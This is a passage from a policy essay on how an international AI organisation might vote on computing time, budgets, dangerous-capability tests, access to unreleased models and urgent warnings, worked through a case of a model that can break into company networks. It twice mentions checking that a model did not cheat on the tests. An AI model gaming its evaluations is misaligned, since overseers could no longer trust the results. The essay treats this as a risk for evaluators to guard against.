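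The weakness of equal votes is clearest in the budget. The 26 members that pay nothing would have exactly enough votes to impose a budget on the twelve that pay. Weighted votes with a two-thirds majority would give the largest payer too much power. It could block every budget, because the others together have only 60% of the votes. Under a double majority of 60% of participants and 60% of contributions, the other eleven payers could pass a budget without the largest payer, but only if all eleven agreed.

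Suspension has to be quick if a user is, for example, running a hacking tool on the shared machines. All four views are compatible with managers cutting off access at once and somebody else confirming the decision later. It matters whether the user may vote on its own case, because the largest payer could block its own suspension under a two-thirds rule. If the protocol excluded its votes, the others would need 40 of the remaining 60 votes to suspend it.

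### The evaluation body: the same illustration

Evaluators should write the tests, largely because the questions must stay secret. Governments can name the risks to test for, such as AI help with biological weapons, but they can't approve the questions without seeing them. Rost describes a useful model from American medical regulation, in which the regulator approves in advance the range of changes a company may make to an AI device. A council could likewise approve a list of risks and limits on how evaluators may change their tests.

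A majority vote in WAICO cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model unless the law of its home state requires it, so access depends on that state's consent. The state can consent once, by accepting a protocol, or separately each time access is requested. Consent in advance is much better for the facility, because a state that can refuse each request will probably refuse when the model is most worrying.

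A protocol should also specify how much access evaluators have to the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and read its output, which may be enough for a minor update. At the middle level, they see some internal data and can train the model further, which suits a significant jump in capabilities. At the highest, they can examine and change the model's internal states, which might suit a major leap in capabilities or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the result.

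ISED distinguishes three audiences for evaluation results. The public needs to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted governments can receive more detail, and the developer may need full details to fix a fault. Supporters of all four views could accept these categories and still disagree about who decides what information each audience receives.

The majority required could also depend on the result. When evaluators find that a model can do something dangerous, they have an example that other experts can inspect. A finding that it cannot is much weaker, because better instructions might have produced the behaviour. Evaluators could therefore report a dangerous capability by simple majority but require a two-thirds majority to report that they found none. They would still have to read the records closely before reporting a dangerous capability, in case the model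 had cheated.

Each cell in the table lists, in order, who votes, the majority required, the time limit and what the full council can reverse. The time limits are illustrative, except for the 20 business days, which come from the EU code.

| Decision | Equal votes | Votes by contribution and vetoes | Separate bodies | Expert bodies | Do the views agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to the computing body | All 38 states; two-thirds; annual session; everything | Contributors, by payment; two-thirds; 60 days; nothing | Participants; simple majority; 60 days; unfair refusals | Participants, on expert advice; simple majority; 60 days; unfair refusals | Partly: governments decide |
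| Computing time | All 38 set a formula; two-thirds; yearly; the next formula | Contributors, by payment; simple majority; quarterly; nothing | Participants, by payment; simple majority; quarterly; breaches of the reserved share | Scientific committee; simple majority; quarterly; the criteria | Yes: no council votes on single projects |
| Budget | All 38; two-thirds; yearly; anything not under contract | Contributors, by payment; two-thirds; yearly; nothing | Participants; 60% of members and of contributions; yearly; spending above a ceiling | Participants, on expert advice; two-thirds; yearly; spending above a ceiling | Mostly: governments decide yearly by qualified majority |
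| Suspending a user | Secretariat acts, all 38 confirm; two-thirds; next session; everything | Managers act, contributors confirm; two-thirds; 30 days; nothing | Managers act, participants except the user confirm; simple majority; 30 days; unfair procedure | Managers act, an independent panel confirms; simple majority; 30 days; nothing | Yes: staff act first and others confirm |
| Choice of tests | All 38 list the risks, staff write tests; two-thirds; yearly; the list | Contributors, with vetoes; two-thirds; quarterly; nothing | Participants list the risks, staff write tests; two-thirds; yearly; the list | Evaluators, within the council's list of risks; simple majority; any time; the list | Mostly: three views let governments name risks and specialists write tests |
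| Access to unreleased models | All 38 adopt a duty for members; two-thirds; 20 business days per model; the duty | Home state alone; no vote; no fixed limit; nothing | Participants accept a duty by joining; no later vote; 20 business days; exemptions | Evaluators choose the depth, within a duty states have accepted; simple majority; 20 business days; the maximum depth | Partly: the home state must consent, once or each time |
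| Publishing a result | All 38; two-thirds; annual session; everything | Contributors, with vetoes; two-thirds; 30 days; nothing | Evaluators, after hearing replies; simple majority; 14 days; errors, by ordering a correction | Evaluators, after hearing replies; simple majority (two-thirds if they found no danger); 14 days; nothing | Partly: dangerous details stay secret |
| Urgent warning | All 38; two-thirds; emergency session, if the rules allow one; everything | Contributors, with vetoes; two-thirds; 24 hours; nothing | Head of the facility warns, participants confirm; simple majority; 72 hours; the power to issue later warnings | Three senior evaluators; two of the three; 24 hours; nothing | No |

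The views are closest on computing, where members mainly divide money and machine time, and furthest apart on the urgent warning, where the decision cannot wait and governments cannot fully reverse it.

### A dangerous model four days before release

Suppose an evaluator finds on Monday that a new model can break into well-defended company networks. The model succeeds in 83 of 100 test attacks, and the facility's protocol treats a success rate of 80% or more as dangerous. The developer plans to release the model on Friday. On Tuesday the developer's home state objects that the test is unreliable and that a warning would ruin the company. The full council next meets in eight months.

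The objection has some basis, because ISED uses the same score as an example and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so the true rate could be below the limit. The evaluators would need about 600 test attacks with the same success rate to raise the lower end to roughly 80%, and they may not have that many good ones. But a model that succeeds 74% of the time is also very dangerous, so the evaluators should still give the warning and state the uncertainty in it.

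The warning would stall under equal voting. Magliveras says that WAICO's Council takes its decisions in plenary session, and he describes no urgent procedure. Even if the rules allowed an online session on Wednesday, 26 governments would have to attend and exhaust every effort at consensus before voting, and the home state could drag that out past Friday. If it came to a vote, the home state and twelve allies could defeat the warning. The Secretariat could warn governments anyway, but it would have no mandate to do so.

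Under weighted votes and vetoes, whether a warning is issued depends on the developer's home state. A leading power could veto a warning about its own developer, and the model would go on sale. If the developer came from a small state, the contributors could issue a warning within a day over that state's objection. They would be following their own rules, but 26 of WAICO's members would have had no say in a warning issued in WAICO's name. The temporary powers in the two draft treaties would not clearly help, because they cover technical limits and banned research, not warnings about individual products.

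A separate body could act in time if its protocol covered warnings. In a post on Völkerrechtsblog, Huang calls for the organisation to have a system for reporting incidents but does not say who could issue a warning. Without a clause on warnings, the participants might spend the four days arguing about their powers. If the home state has not joined, the company might have submitted the model voluntarily for advice, and neither it nor its government would have agreed to a public warning.

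Independent experts would be the least likely to stall. They could confirm the result one day and warn everyone the next, but nobody could overrule them if they were wrong. If their mandate covers only research and publication, telling governments to keep the model off their networks would also exceed it.

The council can avoid most of these failures by voting on the procedure before it has a case. At an annual session, two-thirds of the members could give the facility a standing mandate like this:

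1. On Monday the facility privately gives the developer and its home state the evidence.
2. By Tuesday night a second team repeats some of the attacks and checks that the model did not cheat.
3. If the second team confirms the result, the head of the facility warns all member governments on Wednesday, leaves out the methods of attack and attaches the home state's objection.
4. If the developer releases the model unchanged on Friday, the facility publishes a short notice of the danger and the uncertainty.
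5. The council reviews the case at its next session. It can order a correction, change the procedure or remove an official for misconduct.

This arrangement is as fast as the expert design and has the backing of a decision by all the members. The home state gets a hearing but no veto. It also has a reason to accept the procedure in advance, since it would receive the same warnings about other countries' models. Thirteen governments could still refuse to adopt the mandate, and those with AI companies to protect would have the strongest motive to do so.

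Even after a well-founded warning, only a government with power over the company could stop the release. The company could also refuse to submit its next model. The mandate to warn would therefore be of little use unless the home state's law required developers to submit models for testing.
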